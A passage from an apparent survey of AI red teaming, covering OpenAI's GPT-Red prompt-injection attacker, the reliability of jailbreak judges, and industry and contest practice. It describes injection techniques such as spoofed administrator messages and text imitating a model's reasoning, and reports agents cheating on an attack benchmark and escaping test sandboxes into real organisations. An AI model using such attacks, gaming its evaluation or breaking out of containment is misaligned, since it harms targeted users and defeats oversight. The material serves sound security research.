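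Some of the agents also cheated. Late in one run, after it had run out of real improvements, Claude made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to score well, and began each run from the previous run's best string. This greatly improved its score but not its results on held-out targets. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could copy the chosen text into its starting input, which lowered the loss without improving the algorithm. In another run, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed a rival agent working on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions. A team that automates its attacks therefore needs a test set that the agent can't influence and someone to read the winning code.

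Panfilov and colleagues want every new defence to survive such a loop before anyone trusts it. That seems a reasonable minimum for a defence built on a downloadable model. However, the attacks need the target's gradients, so customers who use a model through its supplier's online interface can't run them. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) takes the same approach to production agents, attacking them in isolated environments to look for recurring failures.

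### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI has gone furthest in automating attacks on agents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections, whereas tools such as PyRIT use an ordinary model as the attacker. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and had it practise writing these attacks, using about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training for its recent products.

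The method is self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as summarising an inbox, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
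4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender meets the final version and carries on with its task.
6. Training rewards GPT-Red if the attack reached its goal. It rewards the defender for resisting and for finishing the original task.

The last condition stops a defender from earning rewards by refusing to do anything. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

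Early trials with a single defender went badly because the attacker settled on a narrow family of attacks. With several defenders, it had to learn what worked on each. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others. This is good evidence that the attacker was adapting to its target, which it had learned to do without a programmer listing the possible adaptations.

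An early version of it also found a new type of attack, in which the hostile text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. Another research group discovered the same type at about the same time. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought fully automated methods could not make such discoveries. This discovery weakens that view, at least for language models.

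GPT-Red has more access to the defender than most real attackers have. It can query the defender before submitting its final attack, sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did in response, and often receives the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. This access is useful for worst-case testing, but someone sending a hostile email to a stranger's assistant would normally have none of it.

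### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports the best-known result. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios copied from a public prompt-injection contest, and human testers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios or goals.

Wallace and colleagues also report results for an untrained attacker, GPT-5.5, in the same scenarios. It did about as well as the people when it had to write an attack without trying it first. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the gap between people and software therefore comes from being able to try attacks on the target first, and part from training.

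The team then tried GPT-Red on a working system. The company Andon Labs had installed an AI agent in OpenAI's office to run a vending machine. The agent chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered at $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. The attack the paper describes used false information to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. Ordinary code that verified the sender could presumably have stopped it, regardless of how the model responded to the message.

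A further trial used a coding agent and ten tasks in which the attacker had to steal data. GPT-5.5, given the same tools as GPT-Red, matched it on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own products more robust, and trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. The remaining failures differ greatly from test to test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
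|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attempts to override the developer's instructions through the user's own messages | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% |
| Saved human attacks from the contest | None, after correction of one scoring error |
| Attacks and types of task withheld from training | From about 11% to almost 50% |

OpenAI highlights the 0.05% figure, but it doesn't cover instructions hidden in third-party content. The last row is the hardest test. For part of it, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also withheld all tasks that involve an agent writing software. Wallace and colleagues say some of the recorded failures are scoring errors, and the tests leave out the extra safeguards around OpenAI's products. Even so, a model that stops 99.95% of one kind of attack may fail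 on a large share of another.

The scores may also not carry over to other attackers, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and most of the attacks in the tests came from GPT-Red too. The human attacks reduce this risk somewhat, though they were written for earlier models. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 20.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

All of GPT-Red's results come from OpenAI, which trained both the attacker and the target and scored the attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that nobody can use it to attack other people's systems. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the experiments or test another company's agent in the same way. According to the paper, GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and attacks spread over several turns.

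### Attackers that anyone can use

Outsiders can still use ordinary models as attackers, and *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested how well this works. In its main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, five times in each of 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 108 of 945 attempts (11.4%). They succeeded least often against Claude (7.9%), followed by GPT-5.4 (9.5%) and Gemini (16.8%), although the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small to be meaningful.

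The models differ much more in single scenarios than on average. In one scenario, the defender had to protect a secret from earlier in the session. When the team repeated it 60 times per model, Claude gave the secret away 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. In another, the attacker claimed an authority it didn't have, which worked 26 times in 60 on Gemini, once on GPT-5.4 and never on Claude. Claude had the best average but was the worst at keeping the secret, which a company would need to know when choosing a model for an agent that handles passwords. Untrained attackers can find such weaknesses for the price of the model calls.

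These tools take some skill to use, since a tester must choose among a growing number of attack techniques. The security company Dreadnode has built an agent to automate that choice. According to its *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, the tester describes the target and the unwanted behaviour in plain language, and the agent picks an attack, writes the code to run it, scores the replies and files the findings. The agent covers language models and agents. It also handles four kinds of attack on conventional models, which garak and PyRIT weren't built for: evasion, model extraction and two privacy attacks. These four don't include poisoning.

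Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one person used Dreadnode's agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in roughly three hours, or about one every 16 seconds. Nobody could type attacks that fast, but a fixed script could replay stored prompts at the same rate, which measures only how much work the agent did. The agent saves time before the attacks start, because the tester no longer has to write the script. The tester still decides which behaviour to look for, and the agent draws on a catalogue of existing attacks. In this respect, the agent resembles the tool by Yao and colleagues more than GPT-Red.

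Automated attack tools exist, but people who design defences do not necessarily use them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews earlier tests of defences for web-browsing agents and finds that adaptive testing was limited. One team had used a single fixed instruction aimed at its defence, and another had not considered attacks tailored to its defence. The benchmark's own attacker refines its attack separately against each defence, for at most ten rounds. Its attacks use visible instructions that hide their purpose, and do not include changes to single pixels.

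### Why people won in one study and lost in another

People did better than software in the 2025 retest of twelve defences, but software won by a wide margin in OpenAI's experiment less than a year later. Automated attackers had improved in the meantime, though the two comparisons also measure different things.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 29 scenarios from the retest of twelve defences | GPT-5.1 in scenarios copied from another contest |
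| Human attackers | A crowd of up to 500, competing for prizes | Participants in a public contest |
| How people's success counts | Anyone in the crowd broke the scenario | Average success rate of human attacks |
| Software | Untrained model that rewrites its earlier attempts | Model trained to attack, with rehearsal |
| People | 100% | 13% |
| Software's result | 69% | 84% |

The third row probably matters most. OpenAI describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. They took scenarios that came with a human-written attack, removed it, and had GPT-Red write a new one. The 13% therefore seems to show how often a typical human attack works, and not how many scenarios the whole crowd could break. The two can be far apart. If 20 people each had a 13% chance in some scenario, independently of each other, the chance that at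 least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.94.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but this simple calculation is enough to change the result from a heavy loss to a win. By contrast, the 100% for people in the 2025 study is the best result from a large group.

The human testers differ as well. A public contest attracts both experts and beginners. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such a contest, probably the one behind OpenAI's figure. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, worked on the analysis with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Public contests are useful for collecting many different attacks, but they don't show what a small team of specialists could do with a month and full access to the target.

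Both GPT-Red and the software in the 2025 study could query their targets, but only GPT-Red had been trained against many models before the test began. Its average success does not reflect the cost of that training. Neither study reports the cost per weakness found, which a company would want to know when deciding between hiring testers and buying software.

Experts who write attacks by hand can also do much worse than either study suggests. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes adaptive attacks that its designers wrote for its scenarios. These succeeded in 5.6% of cases against GPT-5.1, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.1% against GPT-5 Mini. *AgentDyn* concluded that attacks now lag behind defences. Five months later, OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 84% against GPT-5.1. The scenarios were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the low rates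 in *AgentDyn* were probably due more to weak attacks than to a robust model.

On current evidence, software attacks at least as well as most people when someone has set the scenario, the goal and the rule for success. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red misses. In the vending-machine trial, staff identified prices and other customers' orders as targets and wrote those goals down before GPT-Red began.

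## Tests of whether the tools' verdicts can be trusted

An automated attacker can produce hundreds of findings in an afternoon, but each finding is only as reliable as the rule or judge that scored it. Several teams have tested the scoring by having people score the same replies.

### Four scanners on four models

The first hands-on comparison came from Fujitsu Research. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard's open-source scanner and CyberSecEval, a test suite from Meta that concentrates on insecure and malicious code. They sent about 5,000 attack prompts to four language models. For jailbreaks, the tools reported these attack success rates:

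| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Command R was the weakest model in three of the tools' results but almost as strong as the best in PyRIT's. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because each tool sends its own prompts. To check the scoring separately, the team read 1,045 attacks with their replies and decided which had succeeded. All four tools made notable errors, and garak had the largest margin of error, 26%, which the team says corresponds to an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. The team left out replies with an unclear outcome, so the tools would probably make more errors in everyday use.

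Some of the mistakes were crude. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it cleared a reply offering to produce unethical content. A garak rule missed a reply because a colon was missing. PyRIT's judge labelled half of a reply as harmful but cleared the whole reply because the other half was a refusal.

Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's judge the most reliable, but they give several of its margins of error as between 0.01% and 0.2%. A single mistake among the 165 PyRIT results they checked would be 0.6%, so these figures may be fractions misprinted as percentages, with 0.2% meaning 20%. If so, PyRIT's verdicts on multi-turn attacks were about as unreliable as garak's on jailbreaks.

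### garak's scoring in 2026

These results are out of date, since garak has gone from version 0.9 to 0.17 and the other tools have changed too. Nobody appears to have published an equally careful test of the current garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo on the same target. The Fujitsu group returned to garak in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), which compared the verdicts of different evaluators, the team's term for rules and judges. The evaluators disagreed so much in 22 of 25 attack categories that the team called the results unstable. The reported vulnerability scores varied by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the evaluator.

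Disagreement shows that some of the evaluators are wrong, but not which ones. Erez and colleagues therefore add an independent verifier to check the evaluators. This avoids most of the human labelling, but the tester has to trust the verifier.

garak's developers have started to measure their own detectors. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, they compare a detector's verdicts with labelled replies and calculate two figures. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. An example results file, dated January 2026, records 38 evaluated detectors. Users can now see which verdicts to distrust, which they could not do in 2024. But language models supplied some of the labels, so a detector can score well by repeating those models' mistakes, and the developers have not yet evaluated every detector.

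### Judges compared with people

Older tests of judges gave fairly reassuring results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports one in which three experts agreed with each other 95% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with their majority 88% of the time. Several smaller judges agreed with that majority about 80% of the time, though one judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks and another flagged 23% of the harmless replies.

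*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. One judge was a classifier built for HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The other three were small chat models that Gao asked for a yes-or-no verdict. Gao's figures imply that people found 270 of the replies harmful, so a perfect judge would have reported an attack success rate of 45%. The last column below is calculated from the same figures.

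| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

A researcher could report 53% or 3% for the same replies, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the question asked of the chat models, and larger models would probably do better. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers had collected these 596 replies to validate it.

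The HarmBench classifier, which judged 90% of Gao's replies correctly, did far worse on other replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four downloadable models gave to five kinds of attack. They then tested four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. When the requests were sent undisguised, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of a Llama model's replies and 58% of a Gemma model's. The other judges' accuracy was also often close to chance.

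The title exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This mostly excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to doubtful cases rather than all replies. It still suggests that a second judge is little help in checking the replies that the first one flags. According to the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%, although the paper also prints the percentages the other way round.

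Voting among the four judges did not solve this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When the team kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%.

### Why a judge's accuracy varies

Part of the variation comes from how testers define a harmful reply. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A tester who counts only replies that would help a criminal will record fewer successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also examined the requests. One published collection of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. The team found that answering the collection's ten requests about political activities would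 clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven and not in two. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

The style of a model's replies also affects which errors a judge makes. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge can still report attack success rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, if it mostly misses harmful answers from the first and mostly raises false alarms on the second. They cite a case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. A buyer comparing models therefore needs the judge's rates of missed harmful answers and false alarms for each model, not just its overall accuracy.

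Attacks can also exploit the judge's errors without anyone intending it. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a request (up to 10,000 in the work by Schwinn and colleagues) and keeps the reply that looks most harmful to a judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

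In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms. Judges can also be deceived deliberately. Gao found that changes that left the harmful content intact could reverse the verdicts of every judge tested, though the classifier resisted the simpler changes.

### Why people still review the results

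Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 attack attempts, of which 20 truly succeed, and that its judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

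Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or 27%. The tool reports an attack success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. In the general formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give, α is the true rate, h the share of successes the judge catches, and f the share of failures it wrongly flags:

expected reported rate = h · α + f · (1 − α) = 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.98 = 0.067.

If the developers then fix the weakness completely, the judge will still flag about 50 of the next 1,000 attempts. The reported rate will fall only from 6.7% to 5%, so the developers may conclude that the repair hardly worked.

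A tester who knows h and f can solve the formula for α, which gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. This works only if the error rates are accurate. If the judge really flags 6% of failures and the tester assumes 5%, the estimate is about 3.2%.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. Here that gives 1.8%, because it leaves out the two successes the judge missed. But the tester has to measure precision on results like those being corrected. On a sample in which half the replies are harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 95%, and the "corrected" rate would be 6.3%, more than three times the true rate.

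Neither correction shows which 18 alarms are real, and developers need to know that before they can repair anything. Someone therefore has to read the 67 flagged replies, which is far less work than reading all 1,000. The two missed successes are harder to find. A reviewer who also reads 100 of the other 933 replies, chosen at random, has about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them.

Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout reported an attack success rate of 85%, but the same model, Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so a mistaken criterion for success could have affected both. Help Net Security argues that the valuable skill is now triage, deciding which of several hundred automated findings are real risks and which are scoring errors. It adds that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security.

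### Repeating a finding

A correct finding can still disappear when someone repeats the test, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* by sending each of 384 attacks 50 times to an application running on GPT-4o, in a new conversation each time. Many attacks almost never worked, while a second group worked fairly often. A single try would have put some attacks in the wrong group.

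*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which tested models with garak, ran each probe three times per model. Three tries would miss an attack that works 10% of the time with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and garak's default of ten would miss it with probability 0.35. So if a repair did nothing, a developer who repeated the attack ten times afterwards would still have a 35% chance of seeing no success. It takes 29 repeats to bring that chance below 5%. Repeats quickly increase the workload, as the 384 attacks needed 19,200 calls to the target and as many verdicts.

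Results also depend on the number of tries and on temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0 and without a jailbreak. The judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try without a jailbreak and 88% for its best jailbreak, which had about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may come from the extra tries.

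Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their test partly because suppliers update or withdraw them without notice, and partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Testers can reduce the problem of updates by pinning the model to a dated release, as Freenor and colleagues did with the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024. They also need to pin the judge, the testing tool and all settings. They can then tell whether the model or the test has changed, but only until the supplier withdraws the release. The results may also be for an old model if customers are already using a newer one. Testers avoid these problems with suppliers if they run their own copy of a downloadable model.

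A model's relative score in garak can change even if the model doesn't, because the reference group of recent models it is compared with is updated. garak's *Calibration* explains that the score is the model's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the group averages 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 55% scores +1.5, which garak labels much better than average, although the model fails 45% of the test. If a newer group averages 60% with the same spread, the unchanged model scores −0.5. garak's developers acknowledge that frequent updates to the group make runs hard to compare.

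*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns auditors that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, and suggests using the result of many runs as a rough benchmark. Averaging reduces the effect of chance but not the judge's bias, since a judge that wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes will do so in every run. If the model's replies are saved, as they are in PyRIT's database, a tester can correct the bias later by rescoring them with a better judge, even if the original model is no longer available.

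### Confirming a flaw without a judge

Conventional scanners also raise false alarms, but a tester can often check whether a reported flaw is real by trying to exploit it. A successful exploit confirms the flaw without further interpretation, though a failed one is less conclusive.

Engineers can check a source-code scanner's finding by looking at the code it identifies. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark that compares rule-based scanners with language models on real code, requires the models to give the type of weakness, the file and the line for every finding. A reported jailbreak is harder to check, because repeating it only produces another reply that someone has to judge.

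Some tests of agents, such as the one of the email assistant, are closer to exploiting a server. If a hostile message makes the assistant send a planted file to an outside address that the tester controls, the attack has worked. If this happened in 20 of 1,000 runs, the tester would have 20 alarms, all real, instead of 67 that someone has to sort. The check would still miss a file that the assistant posted on a public web page, because the tester is watching only one address.

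## What organisations do: exercise reports and surveys

Organisations that test AI systems have to tell real alarms from false ones. Most divide the work between software and people, but few publish the details. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues analysed six red-teaming exercises on generative models, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and noted that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. Fuller reports have appeared since, mostly from large organisations describing their own work. Surveys and interviews cover companies that are more typical, but their samples are small.

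### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to find conventional security flaws and to attack classifiers. By October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It could no longer do all its testing by hand, because Microsoft was developing many more AI products and each had more ways to fail now that models could handle images and sound and act through other software.

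The team now uses PyRIT to write variations of a prompt, run attacks over several turns and score simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. People still decide which harms matter for a product, plan attacks that involve several parts of a system, and judge replies on specialised subjects such as medicine. In several operations neither the team nor a language model could tell how dangerous a reply was, so the team asked specialists.

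In one operation, the testers wrote the hostile prompts by hand. They used prompts in languages that are rare in training data to find the system's internal functions. They then hid instructions in content the system would read, which made it write a script that called those functions. When the testers ran the script, it extracted private user data. PyRIT could have tried many wordings of each prompt, but a person had to recognise that the steps could be combined to steal data.

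Another finding needed almost no knowledge of AI. Testers scanned the services behind a video-processing application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file that would make the server send requests to machines inside the company's network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. None of the academic papers in the Software Engineering Institute's review reported this kind of scanning.

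Some operations involve no attacker. To look for stereotypes in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender, and sent each prompt 50 times. Software can easily repeat the prompts, but people labelled the gender of the figures. The team thinks a harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a well-meaning user than when it follows a deliberate attack, but most research on AI safety assumes an attacker.

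Testers have to read and look at disturbing material, so Microsoft says they need to be able to stop when necessary and get support. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the work to content moderation and argues that automation should protect testers' well-being and help them develop their skills. It also points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success, which makes it hard to say when software could replace a person.

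Microsoft's report is useful because it describes work on real products, but Microsoft develops PyRIT and chose which cases to publish. The report gives no separate counts of the weaknesses found by the software and those found by hand, so it does not show how much of the work is automated.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI has reported the largest automated search of this kind. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A universal jailbreak would work throughout the attack, so the attacker would not be slowed by needing a new one for each exchange.

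The search took over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. One such chip would have to run for about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks the model solved:

| Test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
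| With the jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. This matters because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that makes the answers worse. Counting solved tasks also avoids having to judge whether a reply "sounds" harmful. OpenAI had improved the safeguards after finding this jailbreak, so the 0% in the last row shows only that the repair worked against a known attack, as a static test would.

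OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms, which had access from 3 June and combined human experts with their own automated methods. OpenAI gave the firms information an ordinary attacker would not have, including the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the classifiers' immediate verdicts. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the release.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and also saw the exact wording of the policies. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

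Even a very large automated search missed universal jailbreaks that others found. The search used 80 years of computing, compared with a few hours of expert work, but this does not show that people are far better attackers. The institute had inside information, and OpenAI does not say whether its testers worked by hand or with software. The automated search had also found a jailbreak that partly worked.

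OpenAI also had specialists in biology and cybersecurity check the examples used to measure how well the monitoring system recognises dangerous conversations. On this deliberately difficult set, the system detected 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for prompt injections and plans to keep running automated attacks while customers use the model.

### Contests and paid testers

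*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, in which 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In two days they submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. People judged every finding. Software recorded each prompt and reply, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

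To win a larger prize, participants had to show that OLMo systematically failed to meet the claims in its documentation. One bad answer was not enough, because any language model sometimes fails. The judges compared each report to a small scientific paper that needed peer review. They also had to decide whether an answer was harmful, which could depend on the user's purpose or on a country's laws and customs. The organisers said that automated scoring "proved more confusing than useful". They thought the best single improvement would be to let participants label the model's replies by hand.

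On the first day, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. The smaller awards unexpectedly let participants produce jailbreaks in bulk to collect many prizes, so the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of the day. One security engineer who had relied on single jailbreaks switched to looking for patterns and eventually earned $2,350.

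The judges also found a mistake in their own system. A separate filter, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful requests, but when it detected one, the system asked OLMo to answer again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of refusing outright. This made jailbreaks easier. Many reports were about this arrangement, which a test of OLMo alone would have missed, rather than about the model.

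McGregor and colleagues prepared the event in three months, and participants lacked good tools for automated attacks, so the contest provides little evidence about whether software would have found more. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attacks more directly, using sessions in which users attacked a set of challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most of the challenges, especially where the attacker had to search systematically. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed a new idea. Users who can write an attack program may also be better at attacking, which may explain some of the difference.

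Gray Swan, the security firm behind the prompt-injection benchmarks described earlier, now runs such contests as a regular service. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new contest with $300,000 in prizes for hiding instructions that hijack AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are paying for it. The rules require a person to control each agent under test, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

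Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. When the company's contests began in 2024, the targets were mostly chatbots, and clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected ones within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because it may involve building a web page or planting an image on a forum. Fredrikson's company supplies testers, so he has an interest in saying they are scarce, but he also thinks a student without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

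Testing agents also takes work that testing chatbots did not, because testers have to keep agents inside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated test. OpenAI reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Gray Swan therefore tries to break out of its own test environments before each contest and watches the agents while they run.

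### Testing military vehicles

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to move adversarial testing out of the laboratory by building a red team that can test self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have shown poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in military operations.

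According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian sees no well-developed way to assess the AI systems already deployed on the battlefield. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he describes a plan of about two years. The team prepares for four months, then spends nine months working on ground vehicles, with four exercises. It then repeats the exercises with drones and records the methods that worked.

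A vehicle is harder to test than an image classifier because it has several sources of information. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team must consider effects on several sensors, not just one. The ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so it may still detect an obstacle that an adversarial pattern hides from the cameras. Bastian adds that an enemy could attack the data links or change the surroundings.

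DARPA plans to give the testers different amounts of information about the system to measure how much access matters. Few other exercises do this, and the results could help show how much white-box tests overstate what a real enemy could achieve. DARPA also plans to combine several contractors into one team, because specialists in computer intrusion may know little about building physical objects that fool a camera.

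The published accounts describe plans rather than results and do not specify how much of the testing will be automated. A program can compute an adversarial patch in simulation, as ART does, but people still have to print it, place it on rough ground and drive the vehicle past it. A team can therefore make far fewer attempts than software can against a chatbot.

### Surveys from 2020 to 2023

Most companies have no AI red team, and the evidence about them comes from interviews and questionnaires. Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study, is based on interviews with a model developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields where security is especially important, such as finance and healthcare. The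 sample excluded start-ups.

| Finding | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Lacked the right tools to secure their models | 22 of 25 |
| Were securing their models at the time | 3 of 25 |
| Had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning | 5 of 28 |
| Were ready to assign staff to it | 6 of 28 |

Three government bodies did not answer the question about tools satisfactorily. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it counts these three as having no tools. Both figures are high, but the lower one is safer to use.

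Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, six said model theft, and only two said adversarial examples. (The printed answers add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations.) Kumar and colleagues suspect that the worry about poisoning came partly from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. The attack libraries have the opposite emphasis. ART, for example, has about five times as many evasion attacks as poisoning attacks.

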